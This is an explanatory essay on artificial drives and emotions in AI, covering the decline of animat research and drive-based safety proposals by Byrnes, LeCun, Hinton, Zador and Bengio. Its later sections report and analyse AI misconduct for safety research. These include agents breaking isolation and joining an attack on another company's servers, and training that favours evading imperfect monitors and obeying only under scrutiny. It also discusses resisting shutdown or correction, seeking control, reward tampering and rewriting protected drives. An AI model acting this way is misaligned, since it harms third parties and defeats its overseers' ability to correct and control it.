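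Pihlakas treats final goals and means differently. He proposes set points for needs like food, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as money. Diminishing returns encourage balance. As the example of the two totals shows, however, each additional unit is always worth something. Most useful AI systems would have an open-ended task from their users in addition to any needs of their own. Limiting such a system's hunger does little to contain the system if its task has no limit.

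Bounded needs still take fewer resources to satisfy than unlimited ones, which matters for proposals to give AI systems what they want in exchange for cooperation. An agent that is nearly certain of meeting its needs also has little to gain from a risky attempt to secure them further. However, the agent might build or hire other systems to guard its supplies, and its own set points don't require those systems to have bounded needs. Pihlakas plans to test this with an agent that can create either well-behaved helpers or helpers that maximise without limit, and has to learn to create only the well-behaved ones.

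## Why research on these architectures shrank

Mainstream machine learning researchers took up curiosity, but work on artificial hunger, loneliness and fear stayed mostly among a few specialists. How much this research shrank depends on what one counts. Each of the usual explanations for the decline fits some systems much better than others.

### Counting papers

The longest series of figures comes from the Simulation of Adaptive Behavior conference, which began in Paris in 1990. Meyer and Wilson published 62 papers from the first meeting, and *SAB96 Registration by August 30th (fwd)* announced 35 papers and 30 posters for 1996. *From Animals to Animats 9* (Nolfi, Baldassarre and colleagues) contains 70 papers from the 2006 conference. *From Animals to Animats 10* (Asada, Hallam and colleagues, 2008) contains 51, selected from 110 submissions. The volumes for 2022 (edited by Gaussier, Wilson,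 Boucenna and colleagues) and 2024 (*From Animals to Animats 17*) are much thinner.

| Year | Submissions | Papers and posters |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | More than 90 | 62 |
| 1996 | Unknown | 65 |
| 2006 | Unknown | 70 |
| 2008 | 110 | 51 |
| 2022 | 23 | 17 |
| 2024 | 30 | 26 |

Submissions to the Simulation of Adaptive Behavior (SAB) conference fell by almost three quarters between 2008 and 2024. The organisers accepted 46 per cent of them in 2008 and 87 per cent in 2024, so the number of published papers fell less sharply. The conference still meets about as often as before. dblp's bibliography page, *Simulation of Adaptive Behavior (SAB)*, lists a meeting every two years from 2004 to 2018, then none until 2022. SAB 2020's *Call for papers for the 16th International Conference* announced a meeting in Cergy-Pontoise, near Paris, for September 2020, but it took place there two years late,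 presumably because of the pandemic.

These figures measure interest in artificial animals generally. Even in 1990, only four of the 62 papers appeared under "Motivation and Emotion". The 2024 proceedings have no section of that name, although the call for papers for the 18th conference, SAB 2026 in Berlin, still listed emotion and motivation among its topics. Submissions to the broader artificial life conference fell less steeply, from 275 in 2008 to 158 in 2021, when it met online.

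*A Systematic Literature Review of Decision-Making and Control Systems* (Maroto-Gómez, Alonso-Martín and colleagues, 2023) gives a different picture. It examined 148 works on how autonomous and social robots choose their actions. A work can appear in several rows of this table.

| | 1990s | 2000s | 2010 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All works | 33 | 38 | 77 |
| Biologically inspired methods | 16 | 16 | 38 |
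| Homeostatic models | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Models of emotion, mood or personality | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| Learning methods | 7 | 13 | 43 |

A little under half of the works in every period use biologically inspired methods, while the share that uses learning rises from 21 to 56 per cent. Designers in this sample continued to use drives, and many combined them with learning.

However, the sample is a poor measure of the whole field. Two of the seven search queries asked for emotional or biologically inspired systems, so the reviewers were likely to find many of them. Broad queries such as "learning", "autonomous" and "robot" would match far more than the 208 papers they screened, so they must have narrowed the search in some other way. The reviewers also build robots of this kind.

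Funding is harder to trace, because nobody seems to have counted the grants for artificial drives or emotions. The European Union's HUMAINE network on emotion and computing ended in 2007, but such networks normally last only a few years. Its members founded an association that still runs conferences on affective computing, the study of computers that recognise, express or respond to emotion.

The clearest decline was in the community that met to discuss artificial animals, which shrank at some point between 2008 and 2022. The number of robots with drives may not have fallen. But robotics and machine learning grew enormously over the same years, so even a steady output of such robots would have become a much smaller share of the field.

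### What Maes got right in 1994

Maes listed the field's unsolved problems in 1994, while the conference was still growing. The most serious was scale, which affected hand-built and learning agents for different reasons.

In a hand-built agent, the designer has to decide which behaviours should suppress or strengthen which others. Maes called scaling such networks up "a disaster", because the connections turned into "spaghetti" that nobody could debug. A learning agent avoids this work but needs too much experience. The Q-learning of the time stored a separate value for every combination of situation and action. A robot with 20 yes-or-no sensors can be in about a million situations, so with ten actions it has some ten million values to learn. Each additional sensor doubles that number, which made such a table unworkable for camera images.

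Maes also complained that learning programs ignored obvious structure in what they sensed, such as how neighbouring cells in a retina tend to respond alike. Convolutional neural networks exploit this structure by applying the same small detectors all over an image. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind combined such a network with Q-learning in a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen. The program didn't need a table of values, because the network could estimate values for images it had never seen.

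Other problems on her list remain. In *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, Yang (2023) still counts formalising and quantifying a robot's motivations among the major challenges in robot design.

| Problem that Maes described | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Hand-built networks do not scale | Still true |
| Designers rarely reuse one another's work | Maroto-Gómez and colleagues made the same complaint in 2023 |
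| Nobody has good grounds for comparing architectures | Still largely true, despite Tyrrell's simulation |
| Researchers know little about goals and how they interact | Homeostatic reward helped, but Yang still sees a major challenge |
| Learning is too slow for realistic tasks | True for about 20 years, then no longer true |
| Learners generalise badly from sensor data | Deep networks largely solved this |
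| Agents explore at random, whatever their needs | Curiosity helped, but random exploration remains common |

Her forecast was therefore accurate about hand-built agents but too pessimistic about agents that learn. The solution to the learning problems came mostly from people who were not building artificial animals. It worked for any reward, so researchers who adopted it had no particular reason to adopt drives as well.

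### Too many numbers to set by hand

Maes's problem of scale also has the best support from individual cases. Tyrrell could not automate the tuning of his simulated animal, and Grand was still adjusting hundreds of parameters in Phantasia more than a decade after he raised the money for it. Yang similarly finds that behaviour-based robotics relied on simple behaviours and fixed rules, and struggled to progress to complex ones.

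A modern neural network has billions of settings, so their number alone cannot have been the obstacle. A training algorithm adjusts them all together, in whatever direction improves a measured result. Grand has to watch his creatures, guess which setting is responsible for a fault, change it and watch again. He also has no single score to improve, because he wants the creatures to behave believably.

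This explanation fits poorly with the systems that had few settings. The Sims ran on a handful of need meters, and Bryson tuned the 26 thresholds of her simulated animal in a few weeks. If hand-tuning had been the only difficulty, other researchers could have built on simple designs like these. Most didn't, so they must have lacked a reason to.

### Few tests in common

Maes thought that the field could not compare its architectures until it better understood the problem of choosing actions. She also doubted that any architecture would be best for every agent. A robot with noisy sensors, for example, should be slow to change its behaviour, or a single wrong reading will make it switch. A robot with few sensors has to rely more on memory. A single test would therefore favour the designs suited to it.

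Shared tests clearly helped research on curiosity, but research on drives also had one, Tyrrell's simulation, which Bryson reused years later. Few groups competed on it, perhaps because few people outside the field cared how often a simulated animal mated. The scores that curiosity research reported on a famous video game were meaningful even to people who had never heard of action selection.

Most experiments with robots were also too short to show the benefits of drives. Of the 148 works that Maroto-Gómez and colleagues reviewed, 81 tested the robot in a single session of less than an hour. Only seven used long sessions on different days, and none of those dates from after 2009. A drive that builds up over hours or days can hardly show a benefit in 20 minutes. A robot that follows a good script may do just as well in that time, and it is easier to build.

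### Products and paying customers

Some of the best-known machines, including Aibo and Jibo, were discontinued because of business decisions or a lack of money. This hurt research too, because laboratories lost Aibo, a cheap, reliable robot that Oudeyer's group and others had used for experiments.

Poor sales explain little of the decline in games, though, since Creatures sold well and still had few imitators. Other studios could copy the need meters in The Sims, and its objects that advertise which needs they satisfy, without doing any research on drives. Poor sales also can't explain the decline of research like Tyrrell's and Gadanho's, which had no customers.

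Consumer demand probably mattered more than whether particular products failed. Most buyers want a machine to do something for them, and a machine with its own needs spends part of its time meeting those needs instead. Recharging also benefits the owner, but a robot vacuum cleaner can handle this with a simple rule about its battery. Elaborate systems of competing needs were worth the trouble mainly in games and artificial pets, where the needs were part of the entertainment.

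### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Rich Sutton, who had served on the programme committee of the Paris conference, offered a more general explanation, which he called the "bitter lesson". He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform systems with human knowledge built in. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, many AI researchers had accepted this by about 2020, when language models were improving predictably with more data and computing power.

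Among emotional architectures, appraisal is the clearest example of hand-written knowledge that later systems learned instead. Marsella and Gratch had to describe by hand every fact their agent needed to react to a pigeon, while language models learned to make similar judgements from text. DeepMind's Atari player also learned many games with one program and no hand-written behaviours.

Commercial games went against the bitter lesson. The norns in Creatures learned from experience, while the Sims followed numbers that designers had typed in, but the Sims' method spread. The bitter lesson also fits poorly with the closure of Creature Labs in 2003 and Sony's decision to drop Aibo in 2006, which came years before deep learning was good enough to replace anything in either product. The fall in conference submissions fits better, but without submission figures for the years between 2008 and 2022,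 it is unclear whether the fall began before or after the first successes of deep learning.

The lesson also applies to some parts of a drive-based design more than others. It counts strongly against writing behaviours by hand, since an agent with enough experience can learn how to reach water, and it counts against hand-set priorities for the same reason. But somebody has to decide what earns reward before an agent can learn to get more of it, and no amount of computing can settle choices such as whether a robot should value company.

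Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, makes a similar point in the Asterisk essay. He divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that engineers have largely mastered the first two but hardly explored the third. He thinks training signals were developed extensively by evolution. Survival and reproduction come too late for a young animal to learn from, so its brain provides earlier rewards for experiences such as warmth, play and bonding. A young songbird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it is copying, but they don't respond to mistakes when the bird sings to a mate. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where it learns associations.

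Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He associates these regions with what the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, the mostly innate part of the brain that supplies rewards and reflexes to the part that learns.

This is good evidence that animals rely on many built-in signals, though the cell types are the weakest part of it. The same regions also control breathing, hormones and body temperature, so many of their specialised cells may have nothing to do with teaching the rest of the brain. The evidence also doesn't establish that engineers need such signals. Language models acquired a wide range of abilities mainly by predicting text, and developers then often train them on people's judgements of their answers. A second network learns from these judgements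 what to reward, so even the training signal comes largely from data. The developers still choose whom to ask and what to ask them, but they don't have to write a formula for helpfulness as Breazeal did for loneliness.

### Old ideas under new names

Some of the apparent decline is a change of vocabulary. Yang's survey describes robots with "value systems" that direct them towards states of higher utility, and traces them back to behaviour-based robotics. It also covers 18 cognitive architectures, which are general designs for artificial minds, and lists eight as having some form of motivation. Work on emotional characters continues at the ACM Intelligent Virtual Agents conference, whose 2026 *Call for Papers* lists emotion among its main topics in agent design and announces that the conference will share a location with that year's conference on affective computing.

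Reinforcement learning has roots in the same community. At the Paris conference, Sutton presented a paper on reinforcement learning for animats and Long-Ji Lin one on self-improving agents. Soon afterwards, Lin introduced experience replay, in which a program stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly. DeepMind's Atari player relied on this technique.

Something similar happened to Simon's interrupts. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* compared four traditions of agent design, ranging from behaviour-based robots to programs that model human problem-solving. All four had moved towards separate modules, some hierarchy or sequence for choosing actions, and a parallel process that watches for events important enough to redirect the agent's attention. Bryson took this agreement between rival schools as strong evidence that the features were useful.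 The parallel process does the job that Simon had given to emotion, though most of its designers never called it emotion.

Absorption into other work best explains what happened to ideas that helped machines do tasks people set for them. It explains much less about what happened to ideas like Kismet's simulated loneliness or the norns' simulated chemistry. A robot with a utility function may have a goal without having a need that builds up over time, and if it always prefers more of something, it is never satiated. Counting every agent with a reward as a descendant of the artificial animals would overstate the field's success by ignoring what was distinctive about it.

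There are signs of a revival under the original names. In *Deadline Extended to August 12*, Khamassi announced a first international workshop on homeostasis and adaptive behaviour, planned for 19 October 2026 at the Berlin conference. The organisers included Cañamero, Gutkin and Yoshida, and Damasio was to speak online. They contrast ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward specified by somebody else, with living things, which have to keep themselves alive. The workshop was planned for a single afternoon and took three-page abstracts, so it is evidence of renewed contact between a few groups more than of growth.

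### A word with too many meanings

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker found that research on emotion in reinforcement learning has no common framework. "Fear" meant a reward and an interrupt in Gadanho's robot, a facial expression on Kismet and a prediction about an undesirable event in EMA. Improving how one of these systems modeled fear did not help the designers of the others, so researchers could not easily build on one another's results.

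Research on curiosity continued even though researchers used the word for several different quantities. Most versions came with a formula and a score on a test someone else had designed, so readers could compare results without agreeing on a definition. Appraisal theory had clearer definitions than most work on artificial emotion, and Gratch and Marsella tested their model against people's reports, but appraisal models were still used mainly in training simulations and research. The vagueness of "emotion" probably made the field less productive, but it probably wasn't why the field was small.

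### Refuted ideas and abandoned ones

These explanations account for the decline better together than separately. Hand-built drives took a lot of work to tune, and most customers had no use for them. Once a general learning method could do the useful parts of the job, people who wanted a working machine had little reason to keep building drives by hand. None of these reasons implies that drives fail to do what their designers wanted.

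A few designs did fail because of technical faults. Tyrrell traced the poor results of Maes's network and Lorenz's reservoirs to faults that would recur in other settings, and agents whose curiosity is based on raw prediction error get stuck on noise. Engineers have good reason to avoid these designs, or at least to repair them first.

Work on other ideas stopped without a decisive test. Sony's ego-parameter never reached a product, Kismet never learned how to satisfy its social drive, and Cañamero's proposal that an emotion should shift many settings together has still not been properly tested. The ideas' loss of popularity is weak evidence about whether they work. Bryson points out that an architecture can spread because its community supports it, and that a useless feature can spread along with useful ones. By the same reasoning, a useful feature can disappear when the project that includes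 it ends.

The true record of drives is probably somewhat worse than the published one, because some ideas that seem untested may have failed privately, perhaps more than once. Bryson warns that some of what engineers know lies in an "unpublished record of failed projects or missed deadlines". Researchers seldom write papers about robots they could not get to work, and companies have even less reason to.

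## Proposals to make AI safe by building in drives

Most designers of artificial drives wanted a machine that could look after itself or seem alive. Several well-known researchers now want to use drives to protect people from AI systems that may become more capable than humans. Steven Byrnes and Anthony Zador base their proposals on the brain, Yann LeCun bases his on planning, and Geoffrey Hinton bases his on motherhood.

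### Byrnes's learner and its built-in teacher

Byrnes, a physicist by training, divides the brain into a steering subsystem, which is largely fixed and supplies rewards and reflexes, and a learning subsystem, which begins life with almost no useful knowledge. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and, by his estimate, makes up more than nine tenths of the human brain. The steering subsystem also does some crude sensory processing of its own. For example, the superior colliculus can detect a face or a sudden movement before the cortex identifies it.

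This leaves the question of how fixed circuits can respond to ideas that a person learns later. Adam Marblestone's essay in Asterisk gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The person feels shame even though the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, and evolution could not have determined in advance which neurons would come to represent one.

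Byrnes's answer is the thought assessor, a circuit that learns to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Shame before a colleague might develop like this:

1. A small child breaks a cup and a parent scowls. The steering subsystem recognises the angry face without any learning and produces an unpleasant reaction.
2. A thought assessor receives signals from many parts of the learning subsystem. It strengthens the connections that help it predict the reaction and weakens the others.
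3. As the child grows, the learning subsystem forms more abstract concepts, such as "someone I respect has seen me fail". These predict the reaction better than any particular cup or room.
4. Decades later, an admired colleague points out an error in a talk. Nobody scowls, but the assessor predicts the old reaction, and the steering subsystem produces it.
5. The reaction acts as a punishment, so the speaker checks the next talk more carefully.

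The table shows the second and third steps with invented numbers and a standard learning rule. The assessor's prediction is the sum of the weights of all active signals. After each event, the weight of every active signal changes by half the difference between the actual reaction and the prediction.

| Event | Prediction | Actual reaction | New weight of "seen to fail" | New weight of "kitchen" |
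|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a cup in the kitchen, parent scowls | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eats breakfast in the kitchen | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives a wrong answer at school, teacher scowls | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Washes up in the kitchen | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The assessor now predicts a strong reaction to failing in front of others and hardly any to kitchens, although nobody specified which signal mattered. This result depended on the child having the right experiences. If the child had entered the kitchen only to be scolded, the two weights would have risen together.

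Some parts of Byrnes's account have support. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company, which is roughly what Kismet's social drive did. In a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, an infant starts with a built-in detector for things that make other things move, and uses it to learn what hands look like. The infant then learns where people are looking by assuming that they tend to look at hands. This shows how a crude innate signal can help a system learn a more complex concept. But Byrnes has not worked out his theory in full biological or algorithmic detail, and has not built an AI system that uses it.

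Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* mentions Byrnes's two routes to AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In "controlled AGI", designers choose whatever drives make the system want what the designers want, even if no animal has similar drives. In "social-instinct AGI", they copy the innate basis of human sociability. Kind people show that the second route can work, at least for people who grow up in a human family. But human social instincts also lead to envy and cruelty, so designers would have to know which instincts to leave out.

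Byrnes expects a brain-like design to replace language models. Marblestone concedes that if language models prove sufficient, the theory has little bearing on AI safety. That concession matters more now that agents based on language models can carry out long, complicated tasks.

### LeCun's hard-wired costs

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, described his design in a 2022 position paper. The system has a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a planner, which looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

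cost of a plan = sum of (intrinsic cost + learned cost) over all predicted states

The designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. It might be high when the robot is damaged, short of energy or hurting somebody. A second network, the critic, supplies the learned cost, which is a prediction of future intrinsic cost based on experience. A robot at the top of a staircase is not yet damaged, but its critic can learn to predict a high cost in such places.

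LeCun now calls this approach objective-driven AI. The user supplies a task, and hard-wired guardrails limit how the system may carry it out. Suppose a robot bringing coffee can take a direct route past a playing child, with a task cost of 1 and a predicted harm of 10, or a detour with a task cost of 3 and no predicted harm. The totals are 11 and 3, so the robot takes the detour. But if its world model fails to predict that the child will run into its path, the robot calculates a total of only 1 for the direct route and takes it, even though its guardrail is intact.

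When Hinton proposed maternal AI in 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been suggesting for years. He named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails and compared them to animal instincts. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models.

The planner exists in a basic form. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm in laboratories it had not seen. Researchers set its task by giving it a picture of the goal, and it chose movements that it predicted would bring the scene closer to that picture. V-JEPA 2 had no built-in penalty for harming people, and nobody yet knows how to express empathy as a formula that a planner could minimise.

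### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton argues that almost any task gives an AI system a reason to adopt two subgoals, avoiding being switched off and gaining more control, because both help it finish the task. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises a September 2026 interview in which he imagined a system told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A more intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, but even it might take control if that was the quickest way to do the job.

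He therefore doubts that people can stay in charge of something far more intelligent than they are. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported that, at a summit in New York around the end of May, he urged developers to give AI a "maternal instinct". He returned to the idea at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), an account by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color, contrasts such a mother with an obedient assistant.

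Hinton's proposal is the least developed of the four because it describes a relationship but does not specify an algorithm. In Tenerife, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which cites EFE. He has not given up the idea, and said in another interview at the festival that AI has to "really care about us", or "we're toast".

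### Zador's small set of wants

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) after an incident at OpenAI in July. About 1,200 AI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which they were meant to be isolated from one another. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but resumed work when another urged it to continue.

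Zador uses the incident to separate knowing from caring. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. By these definitions, the agents knew their actions were harmful but did not care. He argues that animals show that caring can be reliable, because in them a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger system for thinking.

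In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of mice, and mice that had already eaten began to eat voraciously within minutes. Activating about 800 of these neurons was enough, in a brain of some 70 million. The experiment supports the claim that a few cells can redirect a whole animal, but it doesn't show that hunger could still govern an animal able to study and alter those cells.

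*Artificial Id* (2026) may come closest to an engineering version of these proposals. It borrows Freud's terms for a design that connects a drive (the id) to a general-purpose reasoner (the ego), with safety limits meant to surround both. In its experiments, an adaptive drive arose without a task-specific goal. The experiments did not connect the drive to a reasoner or test the safety limits, so it remains unknown whether such a drive could govern a language model.

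### How current training differs

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text, including a good deal about what people consider right and wrong. Its developers then train it further, using ratings from people or other models and automatic checks that reward completed tasks. Some also train it on written descriptions of the character they want it to have.

This further training does not add a separate part that holds the values. As *Against Coercion* (2026) says, the training changes probabilities and does not insert hard limits into the program. A model's tendency to be kind and its ability to write code depend on the same billions of numbers, so training for one can affect the other.

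| | Where the drive would be | What exists | What is only described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | In a fixed part that rewards a separate learner | Evidence from brains, models of single steps | An AI system with both parts |
| LeCun | In the planner's hard-wired costs | World models and planners with a goal picture | Costs for empathy and submission |
| Hinton | In the system's deepest motives | Human mothers | Any artificial version |
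| Zador | In a few wants that govern a larger system | Animal brains | A governed language model |
| Current practice | Spread through the trained network | Models in everyday use | |

Two recent criticisms explain why people are looking for alternatives. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In an invented example, the mission is worth 10 and the penalty for being caught is 10. An agent that follows the rules succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 4. An agent that breaks them succeeds 90 per cent of the time and is caught 30 per cent of the time, so its expected reward is 9 − 3 = 6. Training therefore favours breaking the rules.

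Doubling the penalty lowers the value of breaking the rules from 6 to 3, which makes obedience the better choice. But if further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor until it is caught only 10 per cent of the time, breaking the rules is worth 9 − 2 = 7, so the training has made the agent less safe. Baum adds that separate alignment training may not help, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to respect the rules only during it.

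Yudkowsky (2026) discusses the same incident in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*. He compares the polite part of a model that talks to users with the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely wanted good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. If the comparison is right, a model can express real-sounding concern for people without that concern having much influence on its code, so a useful drive would have to govern both what the model says and the code it writes.

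In Baum's example, a drive would penalise the agent for harm it knew about, whether or not the monitor noticed, which is the main attraction of an engineered drive over ordinary penalties. If the agent's own concern subtracted 8 whenever it broke the rules, it would expect 9 − 8 = 1 from breaking them and choose to obey. Such a drive is hard to train because it has to detect what the agent knows. An agent that earned more reward whenever it failed to recognise a harm might gradually learn to stop recognising harms, which is one way to read Baum's warning about motivated reasoning.

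### Getting a fixed drive to refer to people

A hunger drive can rely on blood-sugar sensors, but no sensor measures whether something is a person. If a designer hard-wires a drive to protect anything with a face, the AI may protect dolls and ignore a person in a motorcycle helmet.

Thought assessors are one reply, since they attach a crude innate signal to a learned concept. But they may attach it to the wrong concept, as the kitchen example shows. If the innate signal were the sound of crying, the assessor might link it to distress, babies or loud noises, all of which would fit most of its early experience.

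Byrnes has also considered the opposite order, in which designers first let a system learn about the world, then search its internal activity for a concept such as human flourishing and attach a high value to it. Language models have made this more practical, because they already have rich concepts of people and researchers can read some concepts from their internal activity. But the pattern they find might represent somebody talking about human flourishing rather than flourishing itself. Researchers could test the pattern on thousands of examples, including films, lies and jokes. A very capable system would still meet untested cases, such as a simulated person or a plan to change human nature, and its concepts would shift as it learned more.

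### Saying what care means

Critics of Hinton have mostly attacked the idea of care itself. Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) collects several of their objections. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects that casting people as helpless babies gives up human dignity. Others point out that an AI could care about people and still not obey them. A mother who considers motorcycles too dangerous may forbid them, and an AI with far more power could forbid almost anything for our own good.

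Suppose the designers define care as keeping one number low:

cost = expected injury + *k* × frustrated wishes

If riding a motorcycle adds 2 to expected injury and a ban adds 5 to frustrated wishes, the AI forbids riding when *k* is below 0.4. Raising *k* gives people more freedom, including the freedom to harm themselves. Whatever the value of *k*, the AI could also reduce frustrated wishes by persuading people to stop wanting motorcycles. The designers could penalise manipulation, but they would then have to distinguish it from honest advice.

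Sony's ego-parameter, which balanced a robot's needs against a person's, also depended on somebody deciding what the person needed. Hinton can reply that good mothers want their children to develop and make their own choices. That is a better target than safety alone, but it doesn't explain how to build an AI that wants this. LeCun's second guardrail, submission to humans, limits paternalism more directly, but it again raises the question of whose orders count when people disagree.

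Another objection in Sina's article comes from evolution. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when *r* × *B* > *C*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper. A mother shares half her genes with her child, so selection favours her help only when the child gains more than twice what she loses. An AI is not related to us, so *r* is zero and no benefit to us is large enough for selection to favour its help.

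Hamilton's rule explains why maternal care evolved, however, and an engineer doesn't have to rely on evolution. Once the mechanism exists, it can also work without kinship, as when people adopt children or dote on dogs. Zador suggests in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that domestication, which made use of animals' social instincts, could inspire work on alignment. In a Russian experiment that began in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes, and within a few generations some pups were eager for human contact. Breeders can therefore make a species attached to unrelated creatures. But the breeders were far more intelligent than the foxes and chose which ones bred. People who hope that a superintelligent AI will care for them would be in a much weaker position.

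An engineer quoted in the same article objects that machines have no feelings and so cannot care. Zador's definition avoids this objection because it depends only on whether knowledge of harm changes what a system does.

### When training produces a different goal

An agent may not come to want the thing it is rewarded for. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. In training, pursuing either goal had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

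The same could happen to a drive for care. If people look pleased whenever an AI has helped them, training won't reveal whether the AI has come to value helping them or pleasing them. Breazeal imagined a robot that learned to influence its caretaker to satisfy its drives, and such a robot would have no reason to prefer honest methods.

LeCun's design partly avoids the problem. Its planner minimises the built-in cost directly, so training does not have to instil the goal in a learned policy. The critic and the world model are still learned, however, and an error in either can lead the planner to underestimate the cost of a harmful plan. In Byrnes's design, the system keeps receiving rewards, so a misdirected motive can be corrected later if acting on it proves less rewarding than expected. This works as long as the system does not resist correction. A system that foresaw the correction might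 avoid the situations that would cause it, just as a person who wants to stay vegetarian might avoid trying bacon in case they like it.

Animals offer only partial support for building drives into AI. Their drives have lasted for millions of years but haven't reliably produced what they were selected for. Selection for eating ripe fruit led to creatures that like sweets, and selection for reproduction led to people who use contraceptives.

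### Tampering with the reward

An agent rewarded for helping people might find it easier to alter the reward signal than to help. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would have a reason not to do this. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his argument, they would tend to protect themselves against "counterfeit utility", preserve their goals and acquire resources unless designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies.

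Byrnes illustrates the argument with someone who thinks the moon is wonderful and hears that a villain plans to blow it up. That person would not solve the problem by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and learning to call it the moon, because people judge a plan by what they value now, and by that standard the paper circle is worthless. In the same way, many people avoid heroin although they believe it would feel extremely good.

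The argument applies only if the agent values people's welfare. An agent that values the reward itself, or a close proxy such as the sight of smiling faces, would get exactly what it wants from a counterfeit. Critics of Byrnes's example add that people often do settle for the paper circle, as when they avoid every argument and call the result harmony. Such people resist anyone who points out the difference, since they judge the criticism by the same mistaken standard. Drug addiction also shows that a reward can change what a person values before they decide whether they want that change.

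Designers can make tampering difficult by computing the reward on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach. This would be sensible in any case, but it may fail, since the agents in the OpenAI incident were also supposed to be isolated.

### Systems that can rewrite themselves

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that in Joscha Bach's MicroPsi, thinking can change goals, priorities and expectations of reward but cannot directly change the needs. Byrnes's steering subsystem and LeCun's intrinsic cost are protected in the same way. This protection worked in MicroPsi because the agent could not edit its own program. An AI that does research on AI could rewrite the protected part or build a successor without it.

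According to Sina, Hinton answers that a mother who could switch off her maternal instinct would choose not to, because she cares about what would then happen to her child. This is Omohundro's point about preserving goals. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since an agent that cares about people has a reason to make sure its successors do too.

If the designers get a drive slightly wrong, the agent has as much reason to stop them from repairing it as it would to protect a correct one. A drive strong enough that the agent won't remove it may therefore also be hard for anyone else to correct. The designers could try to include a wish to be corrected, but they would have to get that wish right the first time.

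A system that tries to keep a drive may still lose it. Suppose a system rewrites itself 100 times, and each time the drive has a 99 per cent chance of surviving unchanged. The chance that it survives every rewrite is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The system could improve those odds by testing each version, provided that it could recognise subtle changes in its own values. Hinton's doubt in October is therefore compatible with his remark about mothers, because a system may accidentally lose a drive that it would never deliberately give up.

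### Bengio's AI without goals and Suleyman's warning

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, has the same worries but concludes that it may be safer to give an AI no goals, because it is so hard to give it the right ones. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that could explain what it has observed, and another uses all of the plausible ones to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system answers questions and is meant to have no preference about how people use the answers.

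It could also supervise other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm. Suppose it assigns a probability of 90 per cent to one theory, under which the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent to another, under which the chance is 20 per cent. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.09 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the supervisor blocks the action, even though the risk under the more likely theory is below the limit.

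Bengio's plan avoids the problems of tampering and self-preservation if he can build a predictor that has no goals. The problem of specification remains, because somebody still has to define harm. The greatest difficulty may be getting companies to use the predictor. They want AI that gets things done, and a supervisor that only answers questions protects people only if companies connect it to their agents and accept its verdicts. Still, Bengio's plan requires less of the AI than Hinton's, which needs it to care about harm as well as be accurate about it.

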